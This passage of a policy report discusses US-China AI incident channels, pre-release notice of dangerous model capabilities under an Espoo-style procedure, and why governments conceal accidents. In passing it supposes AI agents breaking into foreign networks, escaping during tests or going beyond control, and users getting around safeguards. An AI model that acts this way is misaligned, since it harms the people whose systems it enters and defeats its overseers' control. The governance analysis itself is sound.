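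Caixin, a Chinese business publication, ran an opinion article on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that described the next US-China AI dialogue as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th. Both articles appeared before that date, so they do not show whether the dialogue took place or what it achieved.

### Triggers, staff and follow-up

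The White House fact sheet did not define an incident, Stan notes. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the definition would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. According to EconoTimes, public statements as of 17 November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. That was ten days before the date UDN gave for the exchange.

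Bessent said that future talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Outside experts disagree about how serious an incident should be to trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Medicare would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's. The agent in the electricity company's network would also fit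 only Triolo's until it switched something off, and a warning sent then would be late.

Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff to the channel. He added that the channel would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged. A warning about an AI agent may reveal how the developer monitors its models, and the reply may reveal a vulnerability in the victim's network.

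Nobody has announced a permanent host, but the talks so far have taken place within the framework for trade talks. The commerce ministry said that follow-up would continue there, and UDN reported that officials were preparing the November exchange in the same framework. This gives the channel powerful sponsors in Bessent and He, but it also ties the channel to a relationship in which each side routinely withholds things to put pressure on the other. In September the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months, and in November China publicly opposed the new chip restrictions. Chinese officials could retaliate in such a dispute by not answering messages about AI.

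### Competing designs

Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary bilateral channel for technical warnings, run by civilian agencies. Both work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and they wrote their provisional recommendations before the September agreement. The channel would cover accidents, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Officials would use it to exchange facts about incidents, but not to share intelligence or argue about blame. They would also exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep it working.

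The State Department could lead on the American side, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with frontier developers. Elmgren and Koh suggest copying the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose director comes from the State Department and whose deputy is a senior military officer. An AI centre would take its deputy from CAISI. China's foreign ministry could be the counterpart, supported by the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and has the technical staff the ministry lacks. Alternatively, the Cyberspace Administration could lead, to put technical experts in more direct contact.

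China has demanded concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements, and Elmgren and Koh expect American officials to worry that it will do so again. They think the best protection against such demands is for both governments to fear AI accidents about equally, since neither would then be doing the other a favour by joining. They see signs of such fear in China, whose 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

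The design has a weakness in how it handles blame. It sends clearly hostile, state-attributed incidents to other mechanisms, which makes sense once everyone knows what happened, but in the first hours nobody may know. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times article, asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an AI agent in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. In the hypothetical case, Washington's most useful message would be that a private company's test had gone wrong and the government had not ordered it. The rules would therefore have to allow statements about attribution.

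The definition of an incident is also narrow, covering only events that endanger life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare breach would not qualify, though two governments could still discuss such cases in their routine exchanges.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren suggest starting with regular meetings modelled on the maritime talks. Participants would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information about risks and domestic rules, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A co-ordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials and industry representatives. Including companies partly answers Al-Sayed's objection, because the people who know what a model did would take part.

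This design and the technical channel share an author and fit together well, since the meetings would write the rules for the messages the channel carries. The danger is that governments will hold the meetings but never set up the channel. They can meet for years without agreeing on a message format or putting anyone on duty at night. By November 2026, the United States and China had announced a dialogue but no working channel.

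A proposal from the unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing would create a military hotline. The case for it is strongest when an AI incident involves weapons. Al-Sayed warns that an agent could get into military networks connected to nuclear command systems, and that US policy since 2022 has suggested the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a grave enough non-nuclear attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A civilian duty officer at CAISI should not handle such an incident alone.

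But the record of the defence link is a strong reason not to use a military line for everything. Elmgren and Koh chose civilian hosts because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political shocks. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world and including military and non-military subgroups in the wider dialogue. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. A military line could therefore develop alongside the AI channel.

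The remaining option is a multilateral hub modelled on the IAEA. Every participating government would name a contact point, and a small secretariat would authenticate warnings and relay them to affected states. As in the nuclear system, the secretariat could also ask all participants for information when something had clearly gone wrong but nobody had reported it. A hub would suit China's stated preference for the UN, but the United States rejects what Kratsios called "a globalist scheme of control". American officials might see the hub as a first step towards such control, even though it would only relay messages and request information.

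### Two governments or many

Elmgren and Koh defend a bilateral channel on the grounds that the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and that fewer parties means lower costs and fewer competing agendas. The argument that two governments can also act faster is weaker than it looks. The United States and China went from a proposal to an announced agreement in five days, but two months later they had not published a definition, a format or a contact point. Experts from many countries drafted the Early Notification Convention, which contained all three, in less than four weeks. Chernobyl had just frightened governments, but the example still suggests that political will matters more than the number of governments involved.

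A better justification for a bilateral channel between the United States and China is the risk that one government would mistake an AI incident for the start of a war. China might suspect this if an American AI agent entered a Chinese server, whereas Australia would be angry about a similar intrusion but would not suspect an attack. The United States and China have the most reason to misread each other and the worst record of answering each other's calls. They could reasonably build their own channel before agreeing on one for all states.

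That channel would not have helped Australia, because the Medicare breach involved an American company and an Australian victim and so fell outside any US–China arrangement. Twelve jurisdictions investigated the sexualised images that Grok produced, and a bilateral channel would have excluded most of them too. Elmgren and Koh want their design to allow broader participation "as conditions allow", but the United States and China would have little incentive to admit others once the channel met their own needs.

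The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers offer a more hopeful precedent. The American centre began with one counterpart in Moscow and now also exchanges arms control notices with other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, because later agreements gave those states a right to the notices. An AI channel would probably need similar agreements to expand in this way.

A simpler improvement would be a relay rule. Whenever Washington or Beijing sent a warning through the channel, it would also warn any other state the incident had harmed. If an agent had entered networks in China and Vietnam, for example, the government sending the warning would also notify Vietnam. The rule would need no new institution, and either government could adopt it alone. It would still miss incidents such as the Medicare breach, where neither government had reason to use the channel.

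For those cases, governments could build more bilateral lines. Thirty states would need 435 lines to connect every pair, but only 57 if all the warnings came from the United States or China. A hub would need 30. The advantage of a hub is therefore smaller while two countries host most frontier developers, and it grows as companies elsewhere run powerful models. Rich US allies such as Australia could arrange a line to Washington fairly easily. A poorer state that no AI company regards as an important market would have much more trouble and would gain most from a hub.

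A hub would not have sped up the Medicare warning either, since there is no sign that Washington had a warning to relay. Australia is a close ally with many ways to talk to Washington, but no American official had a duty to report the breach to it. On this point Al-Sayed and Triolo are right that reporting by companies has to come first, whichever design governments choose. Elmgren and Koh reply that waiting for mature domestic systems may take too long, and recommend building those systems and the channels between governments at the same time. That seems sensible, since governments can exchange test messages over a channel even when they have few warnings to send.

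A hub would also have to be careful about what it sent to whom. If it told 100 governments about an unrepaired security hole in a server, any of them could exploit it. The secretariat could send the technical details only to the state that had to make the repair, and send the others a general description until the hole was repaired. A wide warning about stolen model weights would do less harm and more good, because the copy could turn up anywhere.

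Other states could set up a hub for AI incident warnings without waiting for the United States and China. It could start with as few as three members, the number of acceptances the Early Notification Convention needed to enter into force. The hub would receive few direct warnings without the states where most incidents originate, but it could still collect reports from affected states, as the IAEA collected radiation readings in 2017 and 2020. Its staff could then notice when several governments had encountered the same AI agent in the same week.

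## Notice and consultation about dangerous capabilities before release

An incident channel is for reporting something that has already gone wrong. Governments may also want to know about a dangerous capability, meaning an ability of an AI model that could enable severe harm, before anyone has used it. For example, a developer might test an unreleased model and find that it can break into software that hospitals in many countries use.

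- A capability notice tells other governments that the model can do this.
- An incident warning tells them that the model, or someone using it, has done it.
- Prior consultation lets them comment before anyone decides whether to release the model, and whoever decides must consider their comments.

A government can give notice without consulting anyone. If it notifies other states the day before a developer releases a model, their hospitals get some warning, but their governments have no say in the release.

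Neither the duty to warn nor the duty to consult fits a dangerous capability exactly. A release is planned, which suggests consultation. But the trained model already exists and a thief could copy it, so a government that knows about it is in a position a little like that of Albania, which had a duty to warn ships about the minefield in its waters. The analogy is loose because a mine explodes without anyone choosing to use it.

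### What the treaty proposals would require

Several proposals begin with domestic registration. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, suggested a national registry to which developers would confidentially report each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would not hand over the model or the data files. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. A registry would give the state of origin information to share with other governments, but would not by itself inform them.

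The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. IDAIS (2023) called for mandatory registration after a meeting in Oxford. A year later in Venice, the group's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed an international body to make sure that states adopted "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires".

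The statement does not define a tripwire, which is presumably a test result that obliges a developer to stop or add safeguards. It describes "early-warning thresholds" as the levels at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". A developer whose model passed one of these thresholds would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, to "domestic authorities". States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. The domestic authorities would co-ordinate with each other, but the statement does not oblige them to send a particular model's results abroad.

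*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more detailed treaty. It calls the treaty "conditional" because training above a set amount of computing power could continue only while government AI safety institutes were satisfied. The institutes would test models during development. If they were not "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", then "states parties should ensure its development is paused". The abstract gives the network of institutes the power to pause development, while the detailed terms leave enforcement to the states.

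This treaty gives other countries a role mainly through their institutes. But Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that, because of security clearances, institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction. Other institutes would then have to accept the results, so an affected state would rely on testers from the state of origin, much as Lithuania relies on data from the operator at Ostrovets.

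*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, considers a framework convention, a treaty whose "initially underspecified obligations and implementation mechanisms are subsequently specified via protocols". They prefer a hybrid that covers a wide range of AI issues and sets firm obligations from the start where states already agree. Otherwise, they warn, the convention could be as ineffective as many earlier ones. Notice of dangerous capabilities would be a reasonable candidate for an early protocol, since it involves sharing information and leaves each government free to decide what its companies may release.

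The strictest terms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. A state must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency before the run starts, and hand over the training code. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, although the agency can extend the deadline. It can also order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.

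The EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. The draft's ceiling on training compute is a tenth of that, so it would forbid most of the models for which a pre-release notice would matter. The draft is also less open to affected states than the Espoo Convention. Those states could win one of the ten elected seats on the agency's 15-member council, but the agency "will not share information about declared training runs" unless it finds a violation.

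None of these terms amounts to an Espoo-style procedure. The review by Scholefield and colleagues of proposals made since 2023 covers audits, licences, pauses and trade restrictions. It describes no right for an affected state to receive an assessment, comment on it and get a reasoned answer before a release. One proposal in the review, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, lists "globally legitimate" decisions about advanced AI among its aims, but the review describes no consultation procedure for making them. Proposals outside the review may include an Espoo-style procedure. Those in the review mostly rely on regulators who could stop a dangerous model, whereas Espoo gives affected states only a right to be consulted.

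### What governments see before release

Governments already test some models before release. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Scholefield and colleagues cite these tests as proof that institutes in different countries can share information about a model. The developers took part voluntarily. The tests gave the British government early knowledge of what the American companies' models could do, but no right to comment on whether the companies should release them.

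States need testers to use this kind of access. By early 2025, the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had safety institutes or similar bodies. China had no official institute, but researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did comparable work. Scholefield and colleagues also report a proposal for regional institutes to serve countries that cannot afford their own.

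Early knowledge of a dangerous capability lets institutions repair vulnerable systems, as the events of May 2026 show. Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious security flaws in widely used software, and banks and other companies were making urgent repairs. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, the US Treasury worked with the country's 11 largest banks to make sure they fixed the flaws, and planned to do the same with regional and community banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was also consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A bank in Nairobi that runs the same software needs the same repairs, but the US Treasury is not responsible for it.

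The United States and China have discussed a more modest arrangement. On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange need not include test results, since American officials could explain how they measure a model's hacking ability without telling China what any particular model had scored.

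Even this exchange had made little visible progress by the Shenzhen summit nine days later. Bessent's account of the meeting, as AsiaOne reported it, did not mention pre-release testing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on safety management but gave no terms, and the claim needs better confirmation. President Trump opposed global AI rules during the same visit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

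### One model through the Espoo steps

Orland, the invented country with the gas power station, now also has a frontier AI developer. Averia has none, but its hospitals use software from all over the world. Both have joined an imagined treaty that applies Espoo's steps to AI.

Orland could consult other states about a model only if its officials had a decision to make. Comments under the Espoo Convention go to officials who will grant or refuse a permit, and if a company may release a model without permission, those officials have nothing to decide. In this example, Orland's law therefore requires a licence to train a very large model and another to release it. Few governments would find it easy to introduce such licences, but without them Orland could only give other states notice.

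#### The listed activity

The nearest AI equivalent to Espoo's heat-output threshold for power stations is a threshold of computing power, which officials can check before training begins. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

Any compute threshold would also go out of date. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about a ninth of that in two years at the slowest rate, and about 1/3,600 at the fastest. One of the treaty proposals would have governments review the threshold every year, while other researchers would revise it as often as every couple of months.

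A list of capabilities would age better than a computing-power threshold. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the red lines that IDAIS set in Beijing. They cover systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks or the building of weapons of mass destruction. But a developer cannot be sure what a model can do before training it. Orland's treaty therefore uses both tests. Planned computing power triggers a short notice before training, and a listed capability triggers the full procedure before release.

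On 10 January 2029, Orland notifies every party that a developer has applied to train a model above the threshold. In May, tests on the finished model show that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software, so the full procedure applies.

#### The affected states

Averia, like almost every other country, has hospitals that the model could help someone attack. In the Hinkley Point case, the Implementation Committee tested whether officials could rule out significant harm abroad. If the same test were applied to a model that anyone with an internet connection might use, every party would be an affected state.

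The treaty can manage this by requiring notice to every state but consultation only with those that ask for it. Some states would drop out, as Moldova did at Rivne. A country with few technical staff might do so only because it could not read the file in time, so the treaty would need to include funding for outside experts.

Drafters would also have to change one of Espoo's definitions, which excludes effects of an "exclusively" global nature. An attack on Averia's hospitals would still count because it happens in Averia, but Orland could argue that the loss of control over a powerful model threatens everyone alike and so falls outside the procedure.

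#### A system card as the assessment file

Developers usually publish a major model with a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card resembles an Espoo file in some ways, since the company that wants permission writes most of the evidence, and the document covers the project, some of its dangers and the measures against them.

But a card normally appears on the day of release, too late for comments to affect the decision. It contains little about particular countries, such as whether Averia's hospitals are unusually exposed. It also rarely compares the release with the alternatives, a comparison the Espoo Convention requires where appropriate.

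Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well but still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. The British institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Averia should therefore treat a low score as more informative than a high one, but only if the testers tried hard to bring out the skill.

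A safety case would make a better file because it must connect the evidence to a conclusion. The British institute has already published a sketch of one for offensive cyber capabilities. Safety cases for nuclear reactors can use a numerical target, such as the US regulators' goal of keeping the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. There is no agreed figure for the risk an AI model poses to hospital software, so Orland and Averia would have to argue about how much risk is acceptable as well as how much there is.

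On 4 June Orland sends the safety case to the 20 states that have asked to take part. A confidential annex gives the test results but does not describe the flaws. Averia's experts may query the model through a supervised connection, as an ordinary user would, but they do not receive its weights.

#### The alternatives

Orland could refuse the release or delay it while hospitals make repairs. It could also limit the hacking functions to approved security firms, or let the public use the model online but forbid the developer from publishing the weights.

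Consultation at this stage comes too late to prevent the model from being trained. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that governments need to act before training because they could not prove to each other afterwards that they had deleted every copy. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. On this view, Averia, like Lithuania at Ostrovets, can ask for safeguards only after the biggest decision has been made.

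That argument is strongest for models that could cause a catastrophe if stolen. The hospital model is a less extreme case, and delaying its release still gives time for repairs. The January notice partly answers Barnett, because Averia can object before training starts. But neither government knows at that point what the model will be able to do, so Averia's objections would have to be general.

#### The time for comment

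| Stage | Orland's power station | Orland's AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply to the first notice | 60 days | 14 days |
| Public and government comments on the file | 75 days | 30 days |
| Talks between the governments | 92 days | 14 days |
| Total | 227 days | 58 days |

The 14-day reply period runs while the developer is preparing to train, so it need not delay anything, but the other 44 days delay the release. Frontier developers now release new or updated models every few weeks, so a rival outside the treaty could release one or two during those 44 days. Yet Averia would have only a month to read a technical file, translate at least the summary, and hear from its hospitals.

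Repeating the procedure for every update would be unworkable, so Orland could license a range of capability and start again only when tests show that a new version exceeds it. The 2025 climate opinion lets states group activities in a similar way. A developer could split one large improvement into a series of small updates, so the licence would have to require comparing each version with the one that Averia last commented on.

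#### Due account

Averia asks for a two-month delay and wants Orland to limit the hacking functions to approved users. It also asks for the firms that make the hospital software to get immediate access to the model so they can find and repair the flaws. On 25 July, Orland's regulator accepts the last two requests but orders a three-week delay. It explains in its written decision that a longer delay would let a rival's similar model reach the public first, and that repairs to the most serious flaws should take about 20 days.

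Averia thinks three weeks is too short, but it has no veto. Orland has probably taken "due account" of Averia's comments, because it answered each one in its decision with a reason that Averia can check. A statement that the regulator had "considered all comments" would not be enough. Some of the reasons may be secret, so Averia's officials would need to see a fuller version of the decision than their public does.

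The duty to share new information matters more here than it did for the power station. Espoo applies it only to information that emerges before construction starts, but users often find ways around a model's safeguards after its release. If users found one in September, Orland should tell Averia at once and reopen the talks. If someone had already used it to attack a hospital, Orland would also have to send Averia an incident warning.

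### Time to repair, and a voice for other states

Early notice helps because repairs take time. Suppose hospitals need 60 days to test and install a repair, and criminals get an equivalent capability 20 days after a model's release. Without notice, the hospitals are exposed for 40 days. With six weeks' notice, they finish two days before the criminals get the capability.

Notice before release leads to repairs only if it identifies what to fix. A message that a model "can exploit hospital software" would worry officials in Averia without helping them, unless the software's makers also received a list of flaws or access to the model. The American banks had specific flaws to fix in May. For biological weapons there may be no equivalent fix, although a health ministry could check its stocks of medicine and ask laboratories to screen orders more carefully.

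Consultation is also useful when there is nothing to repair. Most countries host no frontier developer, so their governments cannot license the models that their people use or that criminals use against them. Governments of large markets can bargain for influence. IDAIS suggested making market access conditional on meeting global standards, and the EU already bars AI systems that break its rules. Averia is too small to do that alone. A right to be heard would constrain Orland less than a veto, but it would at least force Orland's regulator to explain why Averia's hospitals should bear the risk.

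### Imitation, attackers and secrets

The usual objection is that disclosure helps rivals. A developer that learns a competitor's model has some capability knows that the capability is achievable and can put more people on it. After the September summit, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more. After Shenzhen, Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne.

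The objection that a notice would help competitors has limited force for a model about to go on sale. Competitors will be able to test the model themselves on the day of release, so a notice gives them a few weeks' head start at most. The objection is much stronger for a model that the developer uses only internally, because a notice might be the only way a rival would learn about it. But such a model could still be stolen or escape during a test, so exempting it from the notice requirement would create a serious gap. A short statement of the kind of harm the model could cause, without its test score or training method, would reveal less to rivals.

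Helping attackers is a more direct danger, as it is when a hub warns of an unrepaired security hole. Orland can avoid most of it by disclosing the flaws in stages:

1. The makers of the software get the details of the flaws and time to prepare repairs.
2. Averia and other states with exposed hospitals learn which systems need urgent attention, but not how to attack them.
3. All parties get a general notice once most users have installed the repairs.

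Some capabilities would never be disclosed in detail, even at the last stage. If a model helped design a pathogen, Orland would need to notify a few health authorities confidentially, but they would not need the model's answers. Defence-only disclosure also leaves Orland to decide who counts as a defender. Orland would probably trust its allies first, leaving hospitals in unfriendly countries exposed for longest.

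Trade secrets are easier to protect. The Carnegie proposal leaves models and data files with the developer. The MIRI draft requires disclosure of the training code but gives the agency's staff only supervised access to the data, with a log of what they view. A treaty about capabilities can require less disclosure than either, because Averia needs to know only what the model can do, not how to build it.

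A rival might also read a capability notice as a threat, for example if Washington told Beijing that an American company's model could shut down a power grid. Routine notices sent to every party in a fixed format would look less like a message to one adversary. They would seem even more normal if China sent similar notices about its own models, but Chinese officials have the same reasons for secrecy as the Americans.

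The developers' strongest practical complaint is likely to be about delay. If only Orland's companies have to wait 44 days, some of their customers will move to foreign competitors, and the model that reaches Averia may come from a country that consults nobody. Scholefield and colleagues therefore want both the United States and China in their treaty, and consider trade one of the more promising incentives for other countries to join. They also concede that governments might not act until they have seen concrete harm. Notice without consultation avoids most of the delay, since a developer can report the flaws to software makers while it finishes its own tests. Orland could start giving notice without a treaty, a licensing law or anyone else's agreement.

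## Why states stay silent, and how concealment is found out

Orland has been unusually frank. A real government that learns of an accident with an AI model may decide to say nothing, whatever a treaty requires, because a report has immediate costs and nobody may ever discover the silence. A simple inequality describes the choice. The government gains by reporting when

r − a < q × s

Here *r* is the loss from reporting, *a* is the value of the help that a report brings, *q* is the chance that others discover the concealment, and *s* is the government's loss if they do.

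Suppose r = 10, a = 2 and s = 20. The government then loses 8 by reporting, after the help it receives, and an average of 20q by concealing, so it is better off reporting only if q exceeds 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

A government caught hiding an accident usually still suffers the losses it was trying to avoid, so s is rarely smaller than r. If discovery brought only those losses, s would be 10 and q would have to exceed 0.8.

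The inequality leaves out a great deal. Many officials obey a legal duty without calculating what they stand to lose. Domestic politics can matter more than anything foreigners do, and a local official who fears the capital may hide an accident from the national government, which then cannot decide whether to disclose it. Some governments also lack the means to notice a danger. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* points out that timely reporting depends on this capacity as well as on willingness. Governments seldom choose between full disclosure and permanent silence, since they can wait a week or report only part of what they know.

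### Omicron and the cost of reporting

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa detected a new variant of the coronavirus, which WHO named Omicron. They quickly shared its genetic sequence with researchers abroad, and South Africa's government announced the discovery. Many rich countries immediately banned travel to southern Africa, with severe effects on tourism, according to *The End of the Beginning?*

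The United Kingdom was the first to ban flights. It lifted the ban on 15 December, by which time Omicron was already the dominant variant there, according to the article *Omicron*. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, said in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". It added that other countries had found new variants in people with no recent link to southern Africa, and that the reaction to them had been very different.

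The International Health Regulations are supposed to prevent this. States promise to report outbreaks early, and in return other states promise to limit the damage to travel and trade. A government may go beyond WHO's advice, but its measures must not restrict travel more than the reasonably available alternatives. In *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* (2022), Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accept that a travel ban can meet this test if the evidence supports it and nothing milder is feasible. They object that governments imposed the Omicron bans without considering WHO's guidance, and despite evidence that the variant had spread well beyond the targeted countries.

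Governments had broken their side of the bargain before. During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, more than 30% of them departed from WHO's travel recommendations, according to research by Rhymer and Speare cited in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Those recommendations are not binding, so departing from them does not always breach the International Health Regulations. By 3 April 2020, 96 countries had imposed some kind of border measure against COVID-19, according to *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*.

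WHO officials warned that the Omicron travel bans could deter countries from reporting future variants (The Washington Times, 2021). Their prediction is plausible, but South Africa had reported Omicron despite the risk of bans. The inequality suggests one reason, which is that South Africa had almost no chance of hiding Omicron for long, because its scientists were already sharing sequences internationally and other countries were looking for variants. A country with fewer laboratories and foreign partners would have a better chance of concealing a variant, and it could conclude from South Africa's treatment that it should stay silent.

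### Wuhan and the chance of discovery

The fullest account of how the world learned of COVID-19 is *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. WHO commissioned the panel, which reviewed internal documents and interviewed officials in China and elsewhere.

On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business website reported on one of them the next morning, and WHO then learned of the outbreak by three routes on the same day:

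- Taiwan's disease control agency saw the media reports and emailed WHO to ask for more information.
- ProMED, a website that collects reports of outbreaks, published a machine translation of the article, and a monitoring system alerted WHO's headquarters.
- WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin that the Wuhan commission posted that afternoon.

None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government. *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* says Chinese officials informed WHO within a week of identifying the first cases, but according to the Panel, WHO found the news itself.

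WHO could act on the unofficial report because Article 9 of the regulations lets it use such reports, and Article 10 requires the government concerned to reply within 24 hours when WHO asks it to verify one. WHO asked for information on 1 January and made a formal request under Article 10 on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed WHO that day on 44 cases, and WHO alerted every government on 5 January. The delay was far shorter than in the SARS epidemic, when almost three months passed between the first cases in November 2002 and the first report to WHO.

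More important information came out slowly. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when a laboratory in Shanghai released one. Chinese experts publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was passing between people, although the Panel later found that there had been signs by the end of December that this was likely. The Panel's interim report concluded that there was "potential for early signs to have been acted on more rapidly", as quoted in The Journal's *Independent expert panel finds WHO and China could've acted faster* (2021).

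These dates establish delay more firmly than deliberate concealment. Some of the time went on identifying the disease, and the Panel praised the clinicians who raised the alarm. But it found that health officials, from local to international level, "only see downsides" in drawing attention to an outbreak. For a doctor in Wuhan, those downsides could be personal. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist, on 3 January for messages warning colleagues.

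Outside detection therefore made it hard to hide an outbreak's existence, but did much less to reveal how dangerous it was. An AI developer could likewise admit to an intrusion that the victim had noticed without disclosing how the agent escaped.

### Help for the state that reports

The Early Notification Convention's companion treaty, the 1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, gives a state an incentive to admit it has a problem.

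Under Article 2 of the 1986 Assistance Convention, a party that needs help with a nuclear accident can ask any other party, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began elsewhere. The other party must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms. Parties tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could make available. The requesting state directs the work within its territory, and Article 6 protects confidential information that the helpers learn. These terms reassure a government that fears losing control of the response.

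Chile used this route in December 2005, after a construction worker picked up an unshielded radioactive source. IAEA experts advised the Chilean authorities, and doctors at a military hospital in France treated the worker. Chile had little to lose by asking for help, since the accident posed no danger to another country, and it had a patient's life to protect.

Foreign help is probably worth much less to a nuclear power with its own specialists than to a state without them. The Assistance Convention does not oblige anyone to send help, and Article 7 allows helpers to charge for it. A government deciding whether to admit a serious accident therefore knows roughly how much the admission will harm it, but not what help it will receive.

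South Africa's experience was worse. *The End of the Beginning?* argues that patients in southern Africa were often the last to receive the Omicron vaccines that their countries' data had made possible. Some may never have received them.

### The 2024 amendments to the health regulations

WHO's members adopted amendments in June 2024, partly in response to these failures, and they took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but this affects how WHO describes a crisis more than when a government must report one. The assessment under Article 6 still has no time limit.

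The largest changes concern assistance to states. WHO must help them obtain vaccines, medicines and other health products in an emergency, and a new mechanism is meant to help them find money for preparedness. The states' own duties are heavily qualified, and the mechanism is not a new fund.

The changes to r are slight. The Director-General can now help governments settle a dispute over travel restrictions, but cannot lift a ban. A country in South Africa's position would still depend on other countries to show restraint.

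Article 10 now says that WHO "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other states if a government refuses WHO's offer to help assess a serious risk. The Panel had wanted much more, including authority for WHO to publish information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. The amendments gave WHO neither power. They also did little to penalise concealment, since the new committee on implementation exists to help states co-operate and cannot punish them.

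Eleven states rejected the amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines said that they needed parliamentary approval first, and they are expected to withdraw their rejections once they have it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, mainly because they believe the rules interfere with their sovereignty. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). If these governments saw even this mild text as interference, a treaty that let inspectors into AI laboratories would face much stronger opposition.

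### What a report about AI could cost

The closest equivalent to a travel ban would be a ban on the developer's products. If a government reported an accident, other countries could suspend a service worth billions of dollars, while a rival whose models had the same fault said nothing and kept its customers. Reporting could also lead to a pause in training, and Barnett notes that a state which slows its own AI development risks falling behind others. Officials in a country with a narrow lead would therefore have a reason to conceal the accident.

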